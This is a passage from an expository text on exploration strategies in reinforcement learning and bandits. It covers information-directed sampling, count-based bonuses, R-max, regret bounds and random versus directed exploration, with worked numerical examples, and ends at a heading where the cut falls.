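Russo and Van Roy's own proposal, which they first published in 2014, is *information-directed sampling*. It compares two quantities for each action. One is the expected regret on this step, $\Delta(a)$, which is the expected reward of the truly best action minus that of $a$. The other is the information gain, $g(a)$, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about *which action is best*. They measure this uncertainty by entropy. If the agent gives action $a$ a probability $\alpha(a)$ of being the best, the entropy is

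$$H=-\sum_a \alpha(a)\ln\alpha(a)$$

It is zero when the agent is certain and largest when every action is equally likely to be best. The gain $g(a)$ is the expected drop in $H$ from taking action $a$. At each step the agent chooses the probabilities $\pi$ with which it will take the actions, so as to minimise the *information ratio*:

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are averages over those probabilities. An action can earn its place by being cheap or by being informative, and the best mixture never needs more than two actions.

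The ratio yields a bound on regret in a few lines. If it never exceeds $\lambda$, the expected regret on a step is at most $\sqrt{\lambda g}$. The gains over a whole run can't add up to more than the initial entropy $H$, because entropy can't fall below zero. The total regret is largest if the gains arrive evenly, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]\le\sqrt{\lambda H T}$$

for $T$ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, information-directed sampling keeps the ratio at or below half the number of actions. With ten actions and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 339, or 0.034 per step. Russo and Van Roy had already proved the same bound for Thompson sampling, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the new method. Their case for it rests on simulations, in which it beat both Thompson sampling and UCB rules on standard bandits, and on examples in which those rules do badly.

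In the three-action bandit, the truly best action has an expected reward of about 0.940. The expected regret is therefore 0.040 for the familiar action, 0.140 for the 0.8 action and 0.640 for the 0.3 action. The familiar action yields no information, since the agent already knows its value. If the agent takes the 0.8 action with probability $q$ and the familiar one otherwise, the ratio is

$$\frac{(0.04+0.1q)^2}{q\,g}$$

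where $g$ is the information from one try of the 0.8 action. The ratio is lowest at $q=0.4$, whatever $g$ is. So the agent tries the 0.8 action 40% of the time and never tries the 0.3 action, which costs more and reveals far less.

But the ratio doesn't include the remaining time either. With one pull left, the agent would still try the 0.8 action 40% of the time, losing 0.04 in reward on average for knowledge it couldn't use. Russo and Van Roy intend the method for long games, where the best action depends little on the exact step, and they leave problems with discounted rewards to later work. For a short game, the value of information is the better guide.

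### Indirect and cumulating information

In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, an agent faces actions numbered 1 to $K$, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. The agent can also choose action 0, which gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winning action. Action 0 never gives more than 1/2, so it can't be the best action, but after trying it once the agent knows exactly which action is.

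Thompson sampling and UCB rules that use knowledge of this setup therefore never choose action 0, just as they did not choose Kirschner and Krause's revealing actions. With $K=100$, they try about 50 losing actions on average before finding the winning one. Information-directed sampling takes action 0 once, losing about 0.97, and then always chooses the winning action.

In a more practical case, a shop recommends products to a customer whose type it doesn't know. Suppose there are 100 types, each with its own products, and the shop can show ten products at a time. The best display contains only products for the customer's type, so Thompson sampling and UCB rules always fill the display with products for a single type and can need on the order of 100 displays to find the right one. Information-directed sampling shows products for ten different types at once. If customers strongly prefer products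 made for them, it finds the type within ten displays.

Sometimes information becomes useful only after several steps. Suppose an agent faces 1,024 boxes, one of which always holds a prize. At each step, it can either take a certain reward of 0.5 or open any set of boxes. If the prize is in that set, the agent earns 1 divided by the number of boxes opened. Otherwise, it earns nothing. The best action is to open only the prize box, which earns 1 every time.

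Information-directed sampling opens half the remaining boxes at each step and finds the prize in ten steps. During the search, the agent earns about 4 less in expected reward than it would by taking the sure 0.5. Once it knows where the prize is, it makes up the difference in about eight steps.

The knowledge gradient gives these half-and-half tests no value. After the first test, 512 candidates remain, so the sure 0.5 is still the best choice and the agent's best estimate hasn't risen. Only opening a single box could raise that estimate immediately. The agent therefore searches one box at a time if more than 1,022 steps remain, and otherwise takes the sure 0.5 on every step. A variant of the knowledge gradient that considers repeated tries of the same action would solve the earlier two-action example, but it doesn't help here because the agent learns nothing new from repeating a test.

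Information-directed sampling also looks only one step ahead, though it considers changes in the agent's beliefs instead of changes in its best estimate. One step is enough when every test shifts those beliefs a little, but not in an example from *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025). There, an action known to be inferior reveals the best action, but only if the agent takes it twice. The first try has no immediate information gain and every other action has some, so an agent that always maximises immediate gain never tries it.

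### Information the agent has no use for

In the "win-win" argument, any large reduction in uncertainty is a benefit. Russo and Van Roy consider a rule that applies this idea directly. It scores each action by its expected reward plus a fixed weight $\lambda$ times the information the action yields about the *whole* environment.

They test it on a shop that can show a customer any number of its $n$ products. The customer picks their favourite from those on display, and the shop earns 1 if this is the customer's first choice overall, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if the third, and so on. The shop doesn't know the customer's ranking, but it doesn't need to, because it can always earn 1 by showing every product.

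An agent that seeks information about the whole ranking first shows all the products and learns the customer's favourite. It then leaves out the favourite to learn the second choice, leaves out both to learn the third, and continues until the information is no longer worth the lost reward by its own exchange rate. With 1,000 products and $\lambda=0.2$, it stops after 853 rounds, having given up about 846 in reward. It has removed a great deal of uncertainty, but nothing it learned changes what it should show. An agent using information-directed sampling shows all the products every time, because it was never in doubt about the best action.

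*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) compares reinforcement learning with communication, where the goal is to transmit as many bits as possible. In reinforcement learning, bits are "means to maximizing reward and not ends", so the agent must weigh what it gives up to acquire each bit against how much that bit helps it earn reward.

But what is irrelevant depends on the goal, and goals can change. If the shop later lost most of its display space, the full ranking would become valuable. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a version of this for Markov decision processes. In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, an agent scores actions by their expected reward plus their expected information gain. The paper compares this with a method whose confidence intervals are tailored to the current reward. If an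 adversary sets new rewards after seeing the agent's data, the tailored intervals can fail and the agent can stop taking the best action. A suitably scaled measure of information about the environment still works, because it doesn't depend on any particular reward.

### The case for keeping counts

Kandemir and Çelikok's results favour visit counts when the reward is fixed. After $N$ visits, an estimate's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but the information left to gain about where an action leads shrinks faster, as $1/N$. After 100 visits, the first factor is 0.1 and the second is 0.01. An information bonus with a fixed weight therefore soon becomes too small to cover the remaining errors. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states and two actions in which an agent using such a bonus has at least a 1 in 24 chance of taking the best action only a limited number of times, however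 long it runs. Kolter and Ng's theorem identified the same danger in bonuses that shrink too fast.

The fix is to take the square root of the information gain and multiply it by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. The agent's regret then grows only with the square root of time, but this guarantee is no better than the one visit counts provide. The result concerns information about the environment as a whole, so it isn't evidence against information-directed sampling, which seeks information about the best action.

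Another defence of count bonuses is that they don't require a designer to specify the agent's beliefs. Every calculation in this section started from those beliefs, and the answers can be very sensitive to them. If the standard deviation in the three-action bandit were 0.3 instead of 0.2, exact knowledge of the 0.3 action would break even after about 240 later steps instead of 7,900. The break-even point for the 0.8 action would only fall from 2.5 steps to 1.3. When an action looks poor, the value of learning more about it depends almost entirely on the far tail of the belief, which is the part a designer is least able to check. A count bonus helps protect the agent from wrongly dismissing such an action.

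Information-directed sampling can work without a prior in some settings. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for weighted-sum bandits like Kirschner and Krause's that uses confidence intervals instead of beliefs. As the number of rounds grows, its regret approaches the lowest that any consistently good algorithm can achieve. Neither optimism nor Thompson sampling does this in the same setting. In shorter experiments, the new version was only competitive with a UCB rule.

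Computation is the other obstacle. Russo and Van Roy say there is no general efficient way to compute the regret and information gain from an agent's beliefs, because the integrals can have very many dimensions. Recent work mostly looks for cheap approximations:

- *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plans with a learned model of the environment and accepts several approximate ways of representing the agent's uncertainty, including groups of neural networks.
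- Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate information gain from a set of randomly chosen features of each state. On control and navigation tasks their method was competitive with established deep exploration methods.
- *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) skips the integrals and prompts language models to give each action a score for expected regret and another for information gain. The choice is then only as good as the models' guesses.

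*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest of these efforts. Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a language model with nine billion parameters from preferences between pairs of answers. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. The algorithm used 100 small networks, each predicting which answer in a pair would be preferred, and sent the pair on which their predictions varied most for comparison. These networks and their supporting parts increased the parameter count by well under 5%.

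The prompt was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral". All four would have been equally new under a count of exact answers.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. This gain of more than ten times isn't due to better exploration alone, since the algorithm also updated the model continuously and included a change that kept training from collapsing. The comparisons came from a larger model that simulated human raters. (Asghari and colleagues also mention a gain of 1,000 times, but that is a projection to a million comparisons.)

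Their selection rule is simpler than information-directed sampling. It doesn't weigh regret, because every comparison costs the same. It also measures disagreement about which of two answers a rater would prefer, even if neither is likely to be the best of the sixteen. The algorithm could therefore compare two poor answers whose order hardly matters, though all sixteen come from the model's current policy, so they are answers it might actually give.

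## How much effort goes into regions that hold little reward?

A single wasted try matters little, but a bonus rule leads the agent to try every rarely tried action, and a large environment may have thousands of them. Many can lie in *barren regions*, sets of states from which no policy earns more than the agent can already earn elsewhere. The effort spent exploring these regions depends on how fast the bonus shrinks and on whether the agent compares the bonus with anything.

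### How long a bonus lasts

Suppose an agent adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt N$ to each estimate, and a barren action is worth $\Delta$ less than a familiar one whose own bonus is almost gone. Even if its estimates are exactly right, the agent prefers the barren action as long as

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}>\Delta,\qquad\text{that is, until } N\approx\left(\frac{\beta}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the agent visits each state-action pair 100 times. If the region contains 500 pairs, that is about 50,000 visits. The agent loses $\Delta$ in reward on each visit, for a total of $\beta^2/\Delta$ per pair.

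| Shortfall $\Delta$ | Visits per pair | Visits to 500 pairs | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |

The agent quickly abandons a region that is obviously bad. Over a long enough run, it loses far more reward in a region that is almost as good as what it already has.

This calculation ignores travel. If ten barren pairs lie behind a well-explored path of ten steps, and every step of the trip falls short by 0.1, ten bonuses have to outweigh twenty shortfalls, so the agent makes about 25 trips instead of 100. It also ignores onward value, which has the opposite effect. In MBIE-EB, where bonuses carry back to earlier actions, the agent may keep passing through a region's entrance long after the entrance's own bonus has faded.

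The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the earlier example based on Strehl and Littman's proof, $\beta$ was 282. With that value and a shortfall of 0.1, the bonus would take about eight million visits per pair to shrink to the size of the shortfall.

### Novelty seekers and optimists

The two kinds of agent that use count bonuses treat regions with little reward very differently. A pure novelty seeker ignores reward and always takes the action with the lowest count, whereas an optimistic agent also considers estimated reward.

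In a bandit with 500 barren actions and one action that gives 0.1 more reward, a novelty seeker spreads its tries evenly. Over a million steps, it takes the best action only about 2,000 times and loses nearly 100,000 in reward. An optimist with $\beta=1$ loses about 5,000. But an optimist with $\beta=282$ would behave almost exactly like the novelty seeker, because after 2,000 tries of each action the bonuses would still be around 6.3, and a 0.1 difference in reward would hardly affect its choices. The optimist's advantage therefore depends on a bonus small enough for the length of the run.

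An optimistic agent can also skip a region it has never visited if it knows an upper limit on the reward there and that limit is below the reward it already gets.

### Skipping a region with R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds an algorithm around such a limit. The agent keeps a model of its environment in which every state-action pair starts as "unknown". In this model, an unknown pair gives the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an imaginary state that gives $R_{\max}$ forever. The agent calculates the best policy for the next $T$ steps in the model and follows it. Once it has tried a pair often enough, it marks the pair as "known" and replaces the transition to the imaginary state with the transition frequencies it has observed.

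The agent never has to decide explicitly whether to explore. Let $p$ be the probability that its policy reaches an unknown pair within $T$ steps. If the model is accurate for known pairs, its predictions can be wrong only on paths that include an unknown one, so the predicted average reward is at most $pR_{\max}$ too high. The prediction is also at least as high as the true optimum, because the model never underestimates a pair. It follows that

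$$\text{actual average reward}\;\ge\;\text{optimal average reward}-p\,R_{\max}$$

The agent is already doing nearly as well as possible if $p$ is small, and it will probably learn something soon if $p$ is large. Brafman and Tennenholtz use this to prove that the agent reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem, even if it never visits some of the states.

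For example, suppose $T=50$ and an agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying where it is, for a total of 45. An unexplored region lies $d$ steps away along a known path that gives no reward. The model predicts a total of $(50-d)R_{\max}$ for going there. If $R_{\max}=1$, the agent makes the trip only if the region is fewer than five steps away. If the designer sets $R_{\max}=10$ to be safe, the agent will travel up to 45 steps to reach an unexplored region in the same environment.

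A loose limit also makes each visit less conclusive. When the agent tries a pair and gets no reward, it records the zero but still assumes that the pair leads to the imaginary state. It keeps returning until the pair is known, which in the proof takes more than

$$\left(\frac{4|S|\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3$$

tries, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. With ten states, $T=10$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 64 billion tries per pair, and doubling $R_{\max}$ multiplies it by eight. Brafman and Tennenholtz admitted that they had little intuition about how well R-max would work in practice.

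They assume that the designer knows $R_{\max}$, but suggest that the agent could start with a guess and raise it whenever it receives a reward that high. They also warn that a low guess may not encourage enough exploration. Suppose the guess is 0.5, the agent receives 0.45 per step, and a region ten steps away gives 1 per step. Over 50 steps, the model predicts a total reward of 20 for going there and 22.5 for staying. The agent therefore stays, and it never corrects the guess because it never receives a reward of 0.5.

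A designer who knows more about the task can set a separate limit for each state instead of a single limit for the whole environment. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) does this with UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that adds count bonuses to a learned model. Their version caps each state's estimated value at the designer's limit and scales the bonuses to match. In one of their examples, the agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side. Without information about the goal's location, the agent has to search nearly the whole maze, but suitable limits let it rule out the half without the goal. In their analysis, regret from the states the agent can rule out grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while regret from the rest grows with the square root.

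Gupta and colleagues think this explains why practitioners often prefer designing rewards to adding exploration bonuses. Without prior knowledge, even the best general-purpose method has to visit every state at least once in the worst case.

### Guarantees for the worst case

Strehl and Littman proved that MBIE-EB, which uses a count bonus, is *PAC-MDP* ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes"). With high probability, the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal on only a limited number of steps. This limit must be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the required accuracy and confidence, and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee doesn't restrict when these steps occur, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there.

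The proof resembles the one for R-max. At any time, the agent either acts nearly optimally or has a good chance of reaching a pair it doesn't know well. The second case can't happen too often, because there are only $|S||A|$ pairs and each becomes known after $m$ tries. This total includes every pair, relevant or not, since the proof has to work wherever the reward is. The required $m$ also grows with the number of states, because a transition with more possible destinations takes longer to learn. Strehl and Littman therefore get a limit on the order of $|S|^2|A|$. Doubling the number of states by adding ones without reward roughly quadruples this limit.

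The agent may do much better than such a limit, but no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the number of states in every environment. John Langford, in an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Thrun's 1992 paper, cites a proof that for any algorithm there is some environment where it needs on the order of $|S||A|$ exploratory steps to have an even chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

Worst-case limits on regret also grow with the number of states, and the calculation at the start of this section gives a rough idea why. Over $T$ steps, the most expensive shortfall is one that keeps the agent exploring until the very end, so that $|S||A|(\beta/\Delta)^2=T$. The agent then loses $\Delta$ on nearly every step, which adds up to

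$$\Delta T=\beta\sqrt{|S||A|\,T}$$

With 500 pairs, a million steps and $\beta=1$, the loss is largest when the shortfall is about 0.022, where it reaches about 22,000, compared with 5,000 for a shortfall of 0.1. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the environment whose shortfall causes the largest loss, even if the agent's actual environment is nothing like it.

When rewards and transitions can change from one step to the next, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|K}$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) were the first to match this limit without extra logarithmic factors, which they traced to unnecessarily large bonuses. The logarithm in an ordinary bonus stays the same size however often the agent has tried an action, so they made it shrink as the count grows. The agent's estimate plus the bonus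 can then fall below the true value, which means the agent is not always optimistic, but they show that the resulting errors are small enough to preserve the regret bound.

The result holds only when there are enough episodes. With 100 states, four actions and a billion episodes of ten steps, one part of the new bonus stays above the highest possible return until the agent has tried a state-action pair about 400 million times. Zamir and colleagues expect that the constants behind this figure could be much smaller, but the bound would still depend on the number of states.

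### Guarantees for a particular problem

Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, call worst-case bounds "overly pessimistic". Their own bound depends on the *gap* of each action, meaning how much value the agent loses by taking it once and then acting optimally. For an optimistic algorithm called StrongEuler, the main part of the bound is

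$$\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{suboptimal}}\frac{H^3}{\text{gap}(s,a)}\,\log T$$

up to a constant and some terms inside the logarithm. Each pair contributes in inverse proportion to its gap, just as each pair cost $\beta^2/\Delta$ in the earlier calculation. Clearly bad actions therefore add little to the regret, and the total grows with the logarithm of time instead of its square root. In a short run, though, the worst-case bound may still be the lower of the two.

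The bound has two further terms, and both limit how much effort the agent saves in a mostly barren environment. The first applies to the optimal actions and depends on the smallest gap anywhere in the environment. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that recent optimistic algorithms can't avoid a term of this kind. The second covers the early period before the estimates become reliable. It grows with $|S|^2|A|$ when there are more states than steps in an episode and barely depends on the gaps, so barren states still count fully toward it.

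Bounds based on value gaps can also overstate how much exploration low-reward regions need. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a self-driving car that will crash if it runs a red light at a busy intersection. Once the car has run the light, steering one way rather than the other makes the crash only slightly less severe. The two steering actions have nearly equal values, so a gap-based bound allows for a great many tries to tell them apart. But the agent only has to learn not to run the light, which takes few tries because running it is so much worse than stopping.

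Their bound instead accounts for how much reward the agent has already lost by the time it reaches a state. Suppose running the light loses 0.5 in reward and better steering would gain 0.01. The older bound includes a term proportional to $1/0.01=100$, while the new one depends on $1/0.5=2$, apart from factors involving episode length. Dann and colleagues prove this for StrongEuler without changing the algorithm, so the agent was already avoiding the unnecessary exploration that the older bound allowed for.

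They also found that optimistic algorithms can't reach the lowest possible regret, even when actions have no random effects, unless there is only one optimal policy. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) adds that regret bounds can also improve when an environment is nearly deterministic, because the agent has less noise to average out.

According to Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, the best possible algorithm must rule out every *confusing* model, meaning one that matches the true environment wherever the optimal policy goes but has a different optimal policy. The minimum regret depends on how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of evidence against these models. The number of states isn't a separate factor in the formula.

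Finding all the confusing models is generally intractable, and no one has yet found a practical algorithm that reaches this minimum. Boone and colleagues take a step toward one by separating the decision to explore from the choice of how to explore. Before each episode, their agent draws a plausible model from its beliefs. If that model's best policy also looks optimal given the data so far, the agent exploits. Otherwise, it follows a fixed exploration policy. Its regret grows logarithmically, at a rate that depends on how well the designer chose the exploration policy.

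### A bonus that fades faster

An agent can spend less time in barren regions if its bonus shrinks faster. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, BEB (Bayesian exploration bonus), uses

$$\frac{\beta}{1+n}$$

where $n$ includes any imaginary visits from the prior. With $\beta=1$, no imaginary visits and a shortfall of 0.1, this bonus stops outweighing the shortfall after nine visits instead of 100. The 500 barren pairs then absorb about 4,500 visits instead of 50,000.

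MBIE-EB is guaranteed to be nearly optimal for the true environment on all but a limited number of steps. BEB is guaranteed to be nearly as good as a Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs on all but about $|S||A|H^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, ignoring a logarithm. BEB's limit grows more slowly with the number of states than MBIE-EB's, but Kolter and Ng point out that the two are not directly comparable. A Bayes-optimal agent may sensibly stop exploring early and never find the best policy, and an agent that imitates it may do the same.

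Kolter and Ng prove that this can happen in a bandit with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The second always gives slightly less than 3/4, and the agent knows the exact amount. The average of $n$ tries of the first action typically misses the true value by about $0.43/\sqrt n$, so the error shrinks more slowly than a bonus of $1/n$. After 22 tries, the typical error is about 0.09, but the bonus is only 0.045. An unlucky run can leave the estimate plus the bonus below the value of the second action. The agent then switches to the second action and never returns, because that action gives it no new information and the first action's count no longer changes.

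With $\beta=1$, the proof shows that the chance of this mistake is more than 15% when the safe action's reward is about 0.047 lower. An agent that makes the mistake would lose about 47,000 in reward over a million further steps, far more than it would gain by visiting the 500 barren pairs less often.

This theorem covers bonuses of at most $\beta/n^p$ with $p>1/2$. Kolter and Ng summarise it as applying to any bonus that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is too broad. A bonus of $1/(\sqrt n\ln n)$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ but eventually exceeds every bonus the theorem covers. The theorem also does not show that a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$ is safe for every $\beta$, and MBIE-EB's guarantee requires a large enough $\beta$.

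The guaranteed loss also shrinks as $\beta$ grows. For $p=1$, the proof gives a loss of $3/(64\beta)$ per step. Kolter and Ng's theorem for BEB uses $\beta=2H^2$, which is 72 when $H=6$, so the guaranteed loss would be only about 0.0007 per step. A designer who knows how large a loss is acceptable can set $\beta$ high enough that the loss this counterexample guarantees for the $1/n$ bonus falls below that level, but the agent then explores more.

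In practice, experimenters usually choose much smaller constants. Kolter and Ng tested both algorithms on a chain of five states and tried many values of $\beta$. The best value for each was 2.5, and with it BEB earned more than MBIE-EB over 5,000 steps, though they consider the example too small for a rigorous comparison. They also found that a strong but wrong prior could harm BEB. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore too much and earn little for a long time, and that researchers who tested them tended to tune the parameters until the guarantees no longer applied.

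### Accepting a good enough action

When there are very many actions, even trying each one once can be too much. With infinitely many, UCB1 would never finish doing so. Thompson sampling has a similar problem. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) shows this with infinitely many actions whose rewards are fixed numbers drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. However good the actions it has found, the agent always believes that a better one exists among those it hasn't tried, so it never takes the same action twice and its average reward stays at 0.5.

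*Satisficing* means accepting an option that is good enough. The satisficing version of Thompson sampling draws values for the actions, then repeats the earliest action it has tried whose value in that draw is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It tries a new action only if none of the old ones is close enough. In the example with unlimited actions, the agent stops searching when it finds one that gives a reward of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

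Russo and colleagues measure regret with a discount factor $\alpha$, so that early losses count more. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, while satisficing with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ keeps it to at most $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=0.99$, Thompson sampling's regret is 50 and satisficing's is at most 10; for $\alpha=0.9999$, they are 5,000 and at most 100. The satisficing agent searches longer and accepts a smaller shortfall when the future matters more.

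They also simulated four bandits with 250 actions each, three of them with noisy rewards. In each case, the satisficing agent's regret per step fell faster early on. This advantage may not last if the number of actions is finite, because Thompson sampling can eventually find the best action while the satisficing agent may settle for a slightly worse one. Choosing a sensible $\varepsilon$ for the satisficing agent also requires some idea of how long it will have to use what it finds.

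### When the task is not yet known

All these ways of avoiding barren regions assume that the agent knows what it is being rewarded for, or can find out as it explores. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that receives its reward function only after it has finished collecting data, and must then find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward it is given. The agent can't tell in advance which regions will hold little reward, so covering the whole environment makes sense. Exploring this way is useful when designers repeatedly adjust a reward to get the behaviour they want, because the agent can reuse the same data each time.

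For each state and each step of an episode, Jin and colleagues' agent gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an optimistic algorithm to learn how to get there. It saves the policies it learns and collects data by following saved policies chosen at random.

Even this agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below $\varepsilon/(2|S|H^2)$. With 100 states, episodes of ten steps and a tolerated error of 0.1, this threshold is one in 200,000 episodes. There are at most $|S|H$ combinations of state and step to ignore, and reaching one could add at most $H$ in reward, so ignoring them all loses at most $\varepsilon/2$ in expected reward.

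An agent needs much more data if it must also cover regions that hold little reward. An agent that knows its reward needs on the order of $|S||A|H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while a reward-free agent needs at least $|S|$ times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, that is at least 100 times the data. Jin and colleagues' method comes close to this minimum in how its data needs grow with the numbers of states and actions. R-max would also visit every state if it had no reward function, but it would need far more data because its exploration isn't designed for reward-free learning.

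*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later method, by Ménard and colleagues, that uses a bonus of $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$ and needs a factor of $H$ fewer episodes than an earlier one. This is consistent with Kolter and Ng's theorem, because the theorem relies on an unlucky series of rewards to put the agent off the better action, and a reward-free agent receives no rewards while it explores.

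In an intermediate case, the agent doesn't know its task but will eventually face a limited number of reward functions, $M$. For this case, the same paper describes an algorithm whose data requirement grows with $|S||A|\log M$ instead of $|S|^2|A|$. With 100 states and 1,000 possible tasks, $\log M$ is about 7, so preparing for those tasks multiplies $|S||A|$ by about 7, compared with 100 for preparing for every possible reward.

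## Does this reasoning justify directed over random exploration?

The last step of the "win-win" argument is that steering toward rarely tried actions is more efficient than exploring at random. This can be true even if the agent wastes a lot of effort on novelty, so we have to judge this step separately from the earlier ones.

### The case against chance

Thrun and Moller made three complaints about random exploration in 1991. An agent exploring at random repeats harmful mistakes, like a child who keeps burning itself because it is "in its random phase". It also wastes time in regions it already knows well. And many systems of the time explored randomly first and exploited afterwards, so the agent stopped learning at the switch and couldn't adapt when its environment changed. That last problem comes from the schedule more than from the randomness, since an ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε never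 stops exploring.

Their experiment also included a robot that only exploited, apart from a little randomness at the start. It crashed on 11,000 of its 15,000 runs, compared with 4,000 for the directed robot. It found one of the two routes around the obstacle, while the directed robot found both and the random robot found neither. The error in the robot's model of the world, as a share of its initial value, was 2.5% with random exploration, 0.7% with exploitation and 0.4% with directed exploration. Most of the improvement over the random robot's model therefore didn't require directed exploration.

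In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration *dithering*, because the agent randomly perturbs what a greedy agent would do. A dithering agent wastes effort because it keeps trying actions even after learning that they are bad.

Suppose an agent has a million steps and two actions, one of which gives 0.6 less reward on average. An ε-greedy agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ that picks at random from both actions will take the bad one on 5% of steps, or about 50,000 times. For UCB1, Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of times the agent takes an action with shortfall $\Delta$ in $T$ steps is at most

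$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

which is about 311 here. Over ten million steps, this limit rises only to about 362, while the ε-greedy agent takes the bad action about 500,000 times.

Much of the difference disappears if $\varepsilon$ shrinks over time. With $\varepsilon=100/(100+t)$ at step $t$, the agent explores about 920 times in a million steps, so it picks the bad action at random about 460 times. Auer and colleagues also proved a logarithmic bound for a shrinking $\varepsilon$, but setting the schedule requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best action and the others, which UCB1 doesn't require.

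UCB1's advantage also depends on having enough time. Suppose there is one good action, 200 bad actions that each fall short of it by 0.6, and only 10,000 steps. The formula now allows 209 tries of each bad action, or about 41,800 in total. That is more than four times the length of the run, so the bound gives no information about how well the agent will do.

We can estimate the wasted steps in an easy case, where every action always gives its average reward but the agent doesn't know this. UCB1 keeps the sum of estimated reward and bonus roughly equal across actions, so by the end of the run it has tried each bad action about 39 times, using about 7,700 of the 10,000 steps. An ε-greedy agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ that first tries every action once makes about 1,200 bad choices. It wastes fewer steps here because it limits exploration to about a tenth of the run, however many actions there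 are.

### The deep-sea example

The strongest evidence for directed exploration comes from problems in which an agent must take many steps to reach a place where it can learn something. Osband and colleagues illustrate such a problem with a boat on a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Every episode starts in the top left corner. At each step, the boat moves down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts $N$ steps. The boat reaches the bottom right corner only if it goes right every time, and each step right along this diagonal reduces the reward by $0.01/N$.

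A chest sits in that corner. Opening it takes one more move to the right and gives a reward of 1 if it holds treasure or −1 if it holds a bomb. The agent considers the two equally likely. It doesn't know which of its two actions means "right" in each cell, but it can find out by moving from that cell once. The best policy is always to go right if the chest holds treasure, which earns 0.99, and always to go left if it holds a bomb, which earns 0.

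An agent that picks its actions at random has a $1/2^N$ chance of reaching and opening the chest in each episode, so it needs about $2^N$ episodes on average. For $N=50$, that is about 1.1 quadrillion. (Osband and colleagues mistakenly write "over a quintillion".) An ε-greedy agent can do even worse, because it learns to go left to avoid the penalty for going right. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it goes right only 5% of the time in a cell where it has learned this. Its chance of going right in ten such cells in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a random agent.

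A purely greedy agent will probably never open the chest, because the chest's expected reward is zero and going there lowers the agent's total reward.

An agent that values information will also fail if it considers only what it will learn from the next step. Its first move shows which action means "right" in the starting cell. After that, the agent stops going right from that cell, because the move carries a penalty and reveals nothing immediately. The knowledge gradient would have the same problem if applied to each move separately. The chest's contents are worth a lot to the agent, but no single move near the start reveals anything about them.

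An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise. It moves right wherever it knows which action does so and guesses elsewhere. Each failed episode teaches it the correct action in one more cell on the diagonal, so it opens the chest within about $N$ episodes, and in about half that many on average. Osband and colleagues call this *deep exploration*, because the agent accepts a series of penalized and uninformative steps for what it can learn at the end.

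### Randomised value functions

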